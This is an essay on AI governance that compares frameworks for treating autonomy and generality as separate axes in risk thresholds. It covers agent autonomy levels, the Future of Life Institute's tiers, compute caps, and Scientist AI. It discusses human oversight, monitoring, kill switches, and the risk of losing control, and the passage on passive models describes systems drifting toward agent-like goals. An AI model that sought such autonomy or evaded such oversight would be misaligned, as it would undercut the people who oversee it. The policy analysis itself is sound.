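# Autonomy and generality as separate axes in AI risk thresholds

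## What autonomy, generality and risk thresholds are

An AI risk threshold is a line that a company, a regulator or a standards body draws in advance. Crossing it triggers stricter testing, stronger safeguards or extra legal duties, and under some proposals a ban. Many thresholds for advanced AI depend on how capable a model is, or on its generality, meaning how many different things it can do. Some of the danger comes from autonomy, the degree to which a system acts without a person directing or approving what it does. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether thresholds should measure autonomy separately.

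A trading program that buys and sells shares all day places orders without anyone's approval, but it can do nothing except trade. A chat model without tools can answer questions on almost any subject, but it cannot send an email or place an order, and its answers have no effect until a person reads them and acts on them. Although the chat model is much more general, only the trading program could lose a great deal of money before anyone noticed.

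### Autonomy, generality and capability

Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without human direction or approval. Generality is the range of tasks a system can perform competently, including tasks nobody specifically built it for. Capability is how well a system performs a given task or set of tasks.

A system can be high on one of these and low on another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent (an AI system that can take actions through software tools) whose only tool is a calculator. It runs in the background of an application and works through large volumes of sums unsupervised, so it has high autonomy but can do almost nothing except arithmetic. The paper also describes an agent that scores well on benchmarks but has to consult its user before every action, so its capability is high and its autonomy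 is low.

Capability and generality also vary separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives AlphaGo a generality score of 1 on a scale from 0 to 5, because it only plays the board game Go. The paper also discusses a taxonomy by Morris and colleagues (2024), which grades AlphaGo's skill as "virtuoso", meaning at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The same taxonomy rates the leading chat models of its time much lower for skill, as roughly equal to an unskilled human, but across a wide range of tasks.

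Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a separate dimension, efficacy, for how much a system can affect, which none of these three properties measures. A system can be very autonomous and quite harmless. AlphaGo, for example, plays whole games without a human choosing its moves, but those moves affect only the game. To illustrate efficacy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. The example may not isolate efficacy as well as they intend, because the first adviser is also less autonomous. A human has to act on each of its recommendations. Efficacy and autonomy often change together in practice, because giving a system the means to act usually removes a person from the process.

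### A grid of four systems

Crossing autonomy with generality gives four cells, and real systems occupy all of them.

| | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Predictive-maintenance software | Waymo's self-driving car |
| **General** | ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | Perplexity's Comet browser agent |

Predictive-maintenance software forecasts when a machine is likely to fail. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a governance framework from ExxonMobil, classes it with systems that help people decide but leave the action to them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Waymo's car 4 out of 5 for autonomy because it does all the driving itself under certain conditions, with remote staff available for unusual cases. They give it only 2 for generality because driving is one set of related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5, used as a plain chat model, gets 2 for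 autonomy and 3 for generality.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, covers Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that can click, type and move between pages. The Index reports that once users have sent Comet a request, they have little chance to step in or steer until it finishes. It rates Comet at level 4 to 5 on a scale devised by Feng and colleagues, where the user directs the work at level 1 and only watches at level 5.

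The placements are rough judgements. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and product demos and ran no experiments on the agents' behaviour. The scores for Waymo and ChatGPT-3.5 come from a different scale, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted from the car industry's levels of driving automation, so Waymo's 4 and Comet's 4 do not mean quite the same thing. The boundary between "narrow" and "general" is also a choice, since both axes are continuous. A different cut-off could move a borderline system from one cell to another without affecting the distinction between autonomy and generality.

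A single product can also fall into more than one cell. Staufer and colleagues found that autonomy within one chat application can range from level 1 for ordinary conversation to between levels 3 and 5 for a "deep research" mode that works on its own. The grid therefore classifies systems by how people use them, and the underlying model may be the same in each case.

This matters most for the top right-hand cell, which holds narrow autonomous systems: those that act with little human involvement inside one domain. Some of these, like AlphaGo's descendants or a simple trading program, are entirely narrow. Others put a general model to a narrow use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted nearly a million actions by software agents running on the company's Claude models, and one of the most autonomous groups consisted of agents trading cryptocurrency for profit.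 Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated. If they were real, these agents were trading programs built on a very broad model, and a threshold based on the model would treat them quite differently from a program trained only to trade.

### Three senses of autonomy

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that the leading companies still define the term differently. OpenAI's definition stresses accomplishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's stresses a language model's control over its own process and tools. Researchers also use "autonomy" for three different things. This causes more trouble for thresholds than the disagreement over "agent" does, because each of the three would be measured differently.

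Autonomous capability is what a system could complete without human help if someone allowed it to. Lassiter and Bent similarly describe autonomy as a capacity to operate without external guidance, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition is much the same. Permitted autonomy is what a developer or user allows a system to do without asking a human. Feng and colleagues use this sense when they define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement. They argue that developers can set it deliberately, whatever the agent is capable of. Observed autonomy is how independently a deployed system acts. Anthropic uses the word this way in its study of agents, and holds that autonomy is a property of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product together, rather than a fixed property of a model.

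Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows how much the three can differ. For autonomous capability, Anthropic cites an estimate from METR, a research group that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours. This means the model succeeded half the time at tasks that would take a skilled human about that long. For observed autonomy, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was around 45 seconds. Even the longest stretches, about one in a thousand, lasted only about 45 minutes in early January 2026.

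Anthropic points out that METR's five-hour figure measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a human, while its own 45-second figure measures elapsed time, and that a fast model may finish a long human task in minutes. Dividing one figure by the other therefore doesn't measure a gap in autonomy. Anthropic still concludes that people give its models less latitude than the models could handle. That seems plausible, but we can't tell from these two figures how much less.

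Permitted autonomy can change overnight without any change to the model. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Manual approval was the default when Anthropic published its study in February 2026. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would become the default on most paid plans. In October, the company announced that the same change would reach most of its other Claude apps.

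That change raised permitted autonomy, as defined above, because fewer actions now wait for human approval. It is less clear whether it raised risk. Anthropic says that in its own testing, the automated check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. Anthropic is not an ideal source for this finding because it developed the product, but the finding is plausible, since people who have to approve hundreds of harmless actions tend to stop reading them.

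Zheng and colleagues compare this to the way organisations treat staff, where an employee may be able to do a job alone but still need approval first. Their framework has two five-level scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what it is allowed to do, and the agent's capability level limits its permission level. A reviewer assesses the agent's capability, starts from the highest permission that this level allows, and moves down until the risk is acceptable. They applied the method to a data-engineering agent in use at the company, which they rated high on capability and deliberately held to a lower permission level.

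The ceiling doesn't suit narrow systems well, though. A model that only forecasts from past prices is at the lowest capability level, which would limit it to running when a person calls it. Yet Feng and colleagues' calculator agent and many simple trading programs are about as intelligent and run unattended. Zheng and colleagues allow that a less capable system might get more freedom within a tightly limited scope, but their table of ceilings has no obvious place for this exception.

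### What a threshold is

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes thresholds as predefined values above which additional safety measures are needed. The main kinds of threshold differ in what they measure.

A compute threshold is based on how much arithmetic went into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that may have fractional parts. FLOP is a total, and people often confuse it with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. The EU AI Act sets one of its thresholds at 10^25 FLOP. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach that total, which is why developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

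A capability threshold specifies something a model can do and the safeguards its developer must have in place before going ahead. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses such thresholds. It is an example of a safety framework, a company's published policy linking what its models can do to the safeguards it will apply. Some writers reserve the term "red line" for a capability they would consider unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

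A risk threshold is a limit set directly on expected harm. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

A use or deployment threshold depends on where a system works and what it may do there. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and the text they signed lists deployment context as one possible basis for those thresholds. Under the ExxonMobil framework, a supervised agent may act without prior approval only if someone can undo its actions or limit the damage. A coding agent that saves its changes to a version-controlled repository meets this condition because a person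 can restore the earlier version, but an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant does not.

Koessler and colleagues suggest using the first three kinds of threshold for different purposes. Training compute is a poor proxy for risk, but a developer can measure it easily and forecast it before training, so it serves as an initial filter for models that need closer testing. Evaluators then test what the model can do, and most decisions about safeguards depend on capability thresholds. Risk thresholds are the most principled of the three, but estimates of risk from AI are still too unreliable to settle decisions alone, so for now risk thresholds mainly help to set the capability thresholds.

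In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 specialists about 98 statements in autumn 2024. Participants generally agreed that different thresholds should use different metrics, including deployment context and a system's level of autonomy, and that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. The researchers never asked directly whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds were.

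### The question

A system often has to be general before anyone applies a threshold to it. Koessler and colleagues define "frontier" systems as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and the survey defined "advanced AI" in nearly the same words. A program that can only trade falls outside both definitions, however it behaves. Even the AI Agent Index, which covers systems that act, left out agents confined to one domain because it concentrated on those with the broadest impact. A narrow system may still face other rules, such as those for vehicles or financial markets.

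A threshold based only on breadth or overall capability may not cover a system that is narrow but acts alone. There are three main responses to this problem. One is to measure autonomy and generality separately and let each count towards the duties that apply to a system. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has proposed regulatory tiers along these lines. Another is to keep a single threshold on general capability. The third is to tie thresholds to specific harms, or to the setting in which people deploy a system, instead of to either property.

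## The case for measuring autonomy and generality separately

Supporters of measuring autonomy and generality separately argue that a single score for how advanced a system is hides information that regulators need. Two systems may get the same score, one because it can do many kinds of tasks and the other because it can act on its own, and a safeguard that works for one may not work for the other. An early version of the argument, from 2020, used separate measures for a toy problem, and by 2025 the argument had led to a proposal for legal tiers.

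### Splitting one score into several

*Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) argues that many accounts of machine intelligence conflate capability, generality and control, and proposes a formula for each.

They start with the agent characteristic curve, which they took from the statistics of psychological testing. A tester sorts tasks by difficulty and plots how often the agent succeeds at each level. Capability is the area under this curve, and generality is how steeply it falls.

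Comparing two agents with the same capability helps show why steepness is a reasonable measure of generality. Suppose each task is to reach a goal on a grid, and tasks come in four levels of difficulty, each one unit wide. Agent A can reach any nearby goal, so it solves every task at levels 1 and 2 and none above. Agent B has learned to reach goals only in the upper half of the grid, but it can reach those at any distance. If half the goals at every level are in that half, Agent B solves half the tasks at each level.

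| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Capability (area) | Generality (steepest fall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent B** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

The agents have the same capability and the same average mark, but A solves every task up to level 2, while B fails half of even the easiest tasks. Someone relying on A can predict its failures from a task's difficulty, which isn't possible with B. Measuring capability by the area instead of the average also stops impossible tasks from distorting the result. Adding four levels that A could not solve would halve its average, from 0.5 to 0.25, but leave its capability at 2. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) kept the same division in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, where they treated generality as comprehensive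 performance up to a given difficulty.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo define control using entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. Control is the maximum possible entropy minus the entropy of the states the agent is expected to visit. On a grid of 16 squares, the maximum is 4 bits, for an agent that is equally likely to be on any square. An agent that always takes the same route through four squares, with equal time on each, has an entropy of 2 bits, so its control is 4 − 2 = 2. Another agent that also reaches the goal but spreads its time evenly over eight squares has an entropy of 3 bits, so its control is 1.

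Control in this sense means reliability of action, which has little to do with independence from humans. Every agent on the grid moves without anyone's approval, even one that moves at random and so has very low control. Control and independence may even affect risk in opposite directions. Burden and Hernández-Orallo added pits to the grid, defined risk as the chance of falling into one, and argued that more control means less risk because a reliable agent rarely strays from its route. Their argument has a gap because they average control only over grids where the agent nearly always succeeds, so an agent could score well and still walk into a pit on the other grids.

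The paper therefore supports only part of the case. It shows that capability and generality can vary separately, but it holds autonomy constant. It also defines generality more narrowly than usual, and Burden and Hernández-Orallo accept that steepness does not capture performance across very different kinds of task. They describe their three factors as "heavily decoupled" but "not entirely orthogonal". A system with more control over its surroundings gains new options, which may make it more capable, and a system that specialises may have fewer computing resources for other tasks.

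### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, gives autonomy its own scale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The paper's taxonomy rates AlphaGo a "virtuoso".

The taxonomy is mainly a grid, with rows for performance and columns for narrow and general systems. Performance ranges from "emerging" (about equal to an unskilled human) through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" (the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults) to "superhuman". AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence, is superhuman and narrow. A general system's level depends on how well it does at most tasks, so the chatbots of 2023 ranked as emerging even though they could write a competent short essay.

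Morris and colleagues rate autonomy outside this grid, on a separate scale of six levels. The scale runs from a human doing everything without AI to an AI acting as a fully autonomous agent. They say that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but that designers and users decide which level to use. In their example, even once fully self-driving cars are common, people may want a car with no automation to teach a learner, hold a driving test, or drive in weather in which the sensors fail. Similarly, a company could build an AGI and choose not to let it act alone.

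This is a better argument for measuring autonomy separately than any from the grid world. If people choose how much autonomy to give a system, no test of the model alone can reveal their choice. Morris and colleagues conclude that assessors can judge risk more precisely by considering both capability and the style of interaction than by considering capability alone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, rates the taxonomy highly on its treatment of autonomy. The taxonomy does not require autonomy for any level of AGI, so anyone judging a claim to have built AGI knows exactly what part autonomy plays. The paper rates the taxonomy less favorably for having no set procedure for revising its levels and for leaving decisions about benchmarks and certification tied to the company that wrote it.

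Morris and colleagues separate autonomy from generality less completely than it seems, however. In their table matching autonomy to capability, they expect full autonomy only from a general system at virtuoso level or above. No narrow system appears in that row, although they class a fully self-driving car as narrow AI. This is probably because their definition of a fully autonomous agent assumes that it can act as people want without continuous oversight and consult them when necessary. A crude trading program does neither but still runs unattended, which is why a regulator might worry about it.

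*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) handles such programs better because it scores autonomy and generality separately, which allows a very simple system to be very autonomous. Its lowest level, fixed automation, requires an autonomy score of at least 0.95 on scripted workflows, while the next level, for agents built on language models, requires only 0.5 on bounded tasks. These two scores aren't strictly comparable because the tasks differ.

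Generality is also hard to measure. Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark, and they left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass to qualify as general. A later Google DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), concludes that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Legislators who set a generality threshold would have to settle these questions or hand them to a standards body.

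### Profiles instead of a ranking

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to having only two columns for generality because they think forecasting a system's impact requires knowing how narrow or general it is. Lassiter and Bent add that Morris and colleagues grade general systems by a minimum standard of performance, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade them by the number and variety of tasks they master.

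Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score autonomy, generality, efficacy and goal complexity, each from 0 to 5. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Simulations count for least, the physical world counts for most, and "mediated" environments, where a human has to carry out the agent's suggestions, fall in between. Goal complexity is how complicated a goal the agent can pursue.

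| Score | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Acts only as a human dictates | Can only observe | No goal | No task |
| **1** | One automated task | Limited effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task |
| **2** | Several automated tasks, with a human ready to take over | Limited effects through humans, or larger ones in a simulation | One goal, through a longer sequence of actions | A set of closely related tasks |
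| **3** | Most tasks, with human input on critical decisions | Limited physical effects, or larger ones elsewhere | Splits a goal into subgoals | Several different domains |
| **4** | All tasks in certain circumstances | Substantial physical effects, or comprehensive ones through humans | Balances and orders many subgoals | Most human cognitive domains |
| **5** | All tasks, with no oversight | Comprehensive control of a physical environment | Sets its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive domains |

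They then scored four systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had tools to operate a browser and call other software.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AlphaGo** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **ChatGPT-3.5, chat only** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools** | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Waymo's car** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude have the same generality, but Claude scores one point higher on everything else. A threshold based on generality alone would treat them the same. Waymo's car has higher autonomy and efficacy than ChatGPT-3.5, Claude and AlphaGo, but it is less general than the two language models. AlphaGo has the same autonomy score as Claude but scores only 1 for efficacy.

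The comparison between the two language models doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also the stronger model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute its higher goal complexity to better reasoning. A threshold on overall capability might have distinguished the two models without any measure of autonomy. Comparing one model with and without tools would have been a better test. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that such a model's profile could "vary hugely" with its tools and environment, but they don't score an example.

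Their stronger argument concerns how a regulator would use the scores, since each property bears on a different safeguard. Autonomy determines how closely someone needs to watch the system. An agent at level 1 may need only periodic review, while one at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for a human to override it. Efficacy determines how much physical safety engineering and impact assessment a system needs. Goal complexity affects how people can check that the system is doing what they want. A tester can compare an automatic summary with one written by a human, but has no similar reference for a long plan full of trade-offs. Generality helps determine whether rules for one industry are enough or whether they have to span many. A regulator with only a single combined score might know how strict to be, but not which of these safeguards to require.

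The scores are still the judgements of two researchers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that choosing and validating metrics for each property will still take significant work. The properties also overlap. Several steps on the autonomy scale depend on how many tasks the system handles, so a broader system can look more autonomous just because it is broader. Because profiles change with tools and setting, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reappraising agents regularly for each deployment, which would take much more work than testing a model once.

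### Tiers that count strong properties

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes binding rules based on measuring autonomy and generality separately. It expands AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as three properties. A system's tier, from 0 to 3, is the number of these properties it has to a high degree.

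- **Autonomy** is strong if a system can perform tasks with many steps, or take complex real-world actions, without significant human oversight. The institute's examples are self-driving vehicles, robots and financial trading bots.
- **Generality** is strong if a system has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, while AlphaFold and self-driving vehicles do not.
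- **Intelligence** is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 qualify, while GPT-4 does not.

| Tier | Trigger | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | No strong property | None | None |
| **1** | One strong property | None | Safety audits by national authorities, including deliberate attempts to make the system fail |
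| **2** | Two strong properties | Registration with a national authority | Official approval of a company assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
| **3** | All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Mathematical proof that the system meets its specification, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| **4** | Over 10^27 FLOP in training, or over 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

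Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, gives the fullest argument for this scheme in the March 2025 version of *Keep the Future Human* (2023). He holds that the most acute risks come from systems that combine all three properties, as only humans have done so far. A system that lacks one of them is easier to manage. A narrow system may produce surprising results, but only within its scope. A chess program, for example, may play a move no human could predict, but it will only play chess. A passive system mostly provides information and leaves the user to act. A weak system, such as a trustworthy but limited personal assistant, is not capable enough to pose the same danger.

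Aguirre would apply the same test to legal liability. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they were not careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so everyone responsible for the system would be liable and would have to divide the bill among themselves. A developer could face ordinary fault-based liability instead by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, or has strong safety guarantees. He expects this to steer companies towards "Tool AI", which people can control.

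This incentive requires measuring the three properties separately. If a threshold depends only on overall capability, a developer can avoid it only by building a less capable model. If it also depends on generality and autonomy, the developer can keep the capability and give up some generality or autonomy. Many customers might hardly notice, because they need help with a narrow task. A hospital that wants help reading scans, for example, has little use for a system that can also trade shares.

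The tiers work out as follows for five systems.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AlphaFold** | Weak | Weak | Strong | 1 |
| **GPT-3** | Weak | Strong | Weak | 1 |
| **o3** | Weak | Strong | Strong | 2 |
| **Ordinary trading bot** | Strong | Weak | Weak | 1 |
| **Expert-level trading bot** | Strong | Weak | Strong | 2 |

The institute itself classified AlphaFold, GPT-3 and o3, and the results for the trading bots follow from its definitions. The scheme covers the expert-level bot, which a threshold on general capability would miss. Although the bot is completely narrow, its developer would have to register it before training and quantify the risk of major harm, just as OpenAI would for o3.

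### Testing the counting rule

Counting properties gives each one the same weight, which is hard to justify. It puts AlphaFold in the same tier as GPT-3 and an ordinary trading bot, although AlphaFold produces a prediction for a scientist to read and the bot spends money. All three would face the same kind of audit, and their developers would have no duties before training.

Supporters have a partial reply. The count is meant to track how far the three properties converge, and the duties rise much faster than the count, from audits to numerical limits to mathematical proof. Equal weights matter less if most of the danger is in tier 3, where all three properties are strong and weighting makes no difference. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre also makes the duties in tier 1 depend on "risk and use", which would let a regulator treat AlphaFold and the trading bot differently. He adds in a note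 that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. This is sensible, but it weakens the rule, because the system's subject would raise its tier rather than any of the three properties.

The cut-offs also cause problems. Each property counts as either strong or not, so a system that falls just short on all three lands in tier 0 and has no duties, while AlphaFold has to pass an audit. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades would show that the first system was close to the cut-off on all three properties, but a count of yes-or-no answers does not.

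The definition of strong intelligence is also too easy for narrow systems to meet. A program that adds numbers outperforms any human expert at the task it does best. If it works through long batches unsupervised, like Feng and colleagues' calculator agent, then on a literal reading it is strong in both autonomy and intelligence and belongs in tier 2 with o3. The institute lists MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns to play games, as strong in both generality and intelligence, which already puts it in tier 2. If a whole game counts as a task with many steps, MuZero is strong in autonomy too and would need the safeguards meant for AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, by contrast, give mastery of board games only 2 out of 5 for generality. Better drafting could probably fix these cases, for instance by requiring that a system's actions have serious consequences. That would amount to adding something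 like efficacy as a fourth property.

One difference in wording has larger effects. The Future of Life Institute asks whether a system can act without significant oversight, while Aguirre's version also includes systems that "can easily be made to" do so. Suppose a company sells an expert-level general model as a chat product without tools. The company could argue for tier 2 under the institute's wording, but Aguirre's would put the model in tier 3 if a customer could turn it into an agent with a little extra software. The company would then need official approval before training instead of just registration, and its safety case would have to cover controllability and a kill switch that nobody can remove. If the institute adopted Aguirre's wording and kept its own demand for mathematical proof, the company would face an even harder requirement. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that such proofs were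 feasible for quite short programs and simple properties, so tier 3 would have been close to a ban for a large model.

Tier 4 depends only on compute, not on the three properties, so a system that exceeds either limit is prohibited however narrow or passive it is. Aguirre concedes that compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. He also cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems followed the same trend, a result that took 10^27 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^25 three years later, well under the cap. Narrow systems are unlikely to come near the cap, since AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the training compute of GPT-4.

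Aguirre replies that a prohibition needs a clear line that inspectors can verify, and autonomy, generality and intelligence don't provide one. The chips for large training runs come from a few companies, and governments can count the computation. He would adjust the cap as methods improve, and close a loophole by counting the compute used to train any larger model that supplied training data to a smaller one. This is a reasonable defence of tier 4, which is meant as a backstop against superintelligence. But it means the scheme's strictest rule relies on the kind of single measure that the rest of the scheme was designed to improve on.

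Aguirre also concedes that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with deliberately limited planning ability, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. If neither works, a developer that leaves out autonomy to reach a lower tier will have removed very little of the danger, because someone else can add autonomy later.

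## The case for a single threshold on general capability

A regulator may gain little from measuring a new general model's autonomy if someone else can add autonomy later. Supporters of a single threshold can accept that autonomy and generality are different properties and still argue that general capability is a good enough proxy for both among the systems able to do the most damage.

Three of the arguments for this view concern facts: acting alone for a long time takes broad skills, people can easily turn a general model into an agent, and competition gives them a reason to do so. A fourth, about administrative convenience, is that officials can more easily apply one threshold that they can measure early than several that they can't, which could be true even if autonomy and generality were unrelated.

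### Long tasks need broad skills

Someone who asks an agent to organise a conference can't foresee every problem it will face. The venue may be double-booked, the contract may contain an odd clause, or a payment may fail. The longer an agent works alone in an open environment, the more of these problems it meets and the more kinds of skill it needs.

As a rough illustration, suppose an agent must solve 20 unrelated, unforeseen problems to finish a job. An agent that can solve 95% of the problems that might arise would finish about 36% of such jobs (0.95^20), while one that can solve 80% would finish about 1%. On these assumptions, any system that reliably does long jobs alone must be broad, so a threshold on breadth would catch it. Checking whether tested systems follow this pattern requires statistical analysis of their results.

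The argument depends on the environment being open, and many environments aren't. A trading program runs all day, but it repeats one short task in a market that its designers chose. Waymo's car can drive for hours despite its low generality score. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also treats self-driving systems as agents with a narrow range of intelligence. The argument is also about doing long jobs well, whereas a narrow program may keep acting after it meets a problem it can't solve, which could be worse than stopping. And even if long independent work in an open environment requires breadth, a broad model may do no independent work at all.

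*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a way to get broad competence without a single broad agent. The basic unit of Drexler's model, Comprehensive AI Services, is a service, which the Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. One service might compare venues for the conference, another might check the contract, and a person could pass the results between them. Developing new AI systems can itself be a service, so the collection can grow to cover tasks that no existing service can do. In his 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" is the counterpart of "general" in AGI. Such a collection can produce agents, but it doesn't need one at its centre.

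Drexler's model poses two problems for a single threshold. A regulator who tests each service separately may find nothing general enough to regulate, while one who tests the whole collection may find great generality and very little autonomy. But someone still has to divide up the work and respond when the venue cancels. If a program does that without supervision, the collection has become an agent, and the program probably needs much of the breadth that the services were supposed to make unnecessary. Drexler's model shows that a system can be broadly competent without acting independently, but not that systems will stay that way once customers want the whole job done for them.

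### Turning a general model into an agent

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who distinguishes tools from agents by one step. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure, but a tool then shows the result to its user, whereas an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky concluded that a very capable system could remain a tool, because programmers can separate the two steps. But the same fact also supports a single threshold, since if a tool lacks only the last step, anyone with access to the model can write it.

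In practice, a model becomes an agent through a scaffold, which is software that connects the model to tools, stores notes for it as memory, and feeds the results back so that it can choose what to do next. Bengio and colleagues accept that a scaffold could turn even a model designed to be passive into an agent. The user would repeatedly ask the model what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and the software would carry out each answer.

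Improving a finished model also takes little compute compared with training it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with between 10^25 and 4 × 10^25. When the paper was written, further training after the main run usually took about 1% of the main run's compute. These estimates cover many kinds of improvement and measure capability, so they are only indirect evidence about autonomy.

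The best objection to treating every general model as an agent is that a scaffold lets a model act but doesn't give it a company's passwords or permission to spend its money. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also restrict the tools that customers connect to it and cut off customers who break the rules. Treating the model as an agent anyway gives the developer no credit for these restrictions and removes the incentive that Aguirre wanted to create for building passive systems. The objection is much weaker for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't control what people do with them. A regulator could reasonably presume that those models are potential agents and let the developers of hosted models show that theirs are not.

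### A general model designed not to act

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the stronger claim that as developers train AIs to be more effective, they tend to behave more like agents, whether or not the developers intend it. If that is right, leaving out the scaffold would not be enough to keep a very capable general model passive. The most developed attempt to avoid this agent-like behavior is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero that year to build it.

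The proposal divides agency into three parts: intelligence, affordances (the actions available to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs all three to pose most of the risks of losing human control. They would keep the intelligence, remove the goals, and limit the system's actions to reporting probabilities. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the system might return 0.05 for the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030".

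Two features of its training are supposed to keep the system from acquiring goals, and the first is how the data is presented. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, and may pick up the aims of the people who wrote it. LawZero would instead record most text as a fact about who said what. "A newspaper reported that the bridge is safe" is entered as true, while "the bridge is safe" is treated as an unknown whose probability the system must estimate. The system therefore learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it.

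The other feature is consequence-invariance, meaning that training never rewards the system for what happens as a result of its predictions. LawZero gives the example of a Brazil player at the World Cup who predicts that his team will lose and can make the prediction accurate by throwing the game. Scientist AI would train only on a fixed set of past data, so it would gain nothing by steering events towards its forecasts. It could still predict the effects of publishing a forecast if someone asked.

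A separate program, the guardrail, uses these predictions to decide what to release. Suppose a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm. The guardrail compares that with the risk of not answering and withholds the answer.

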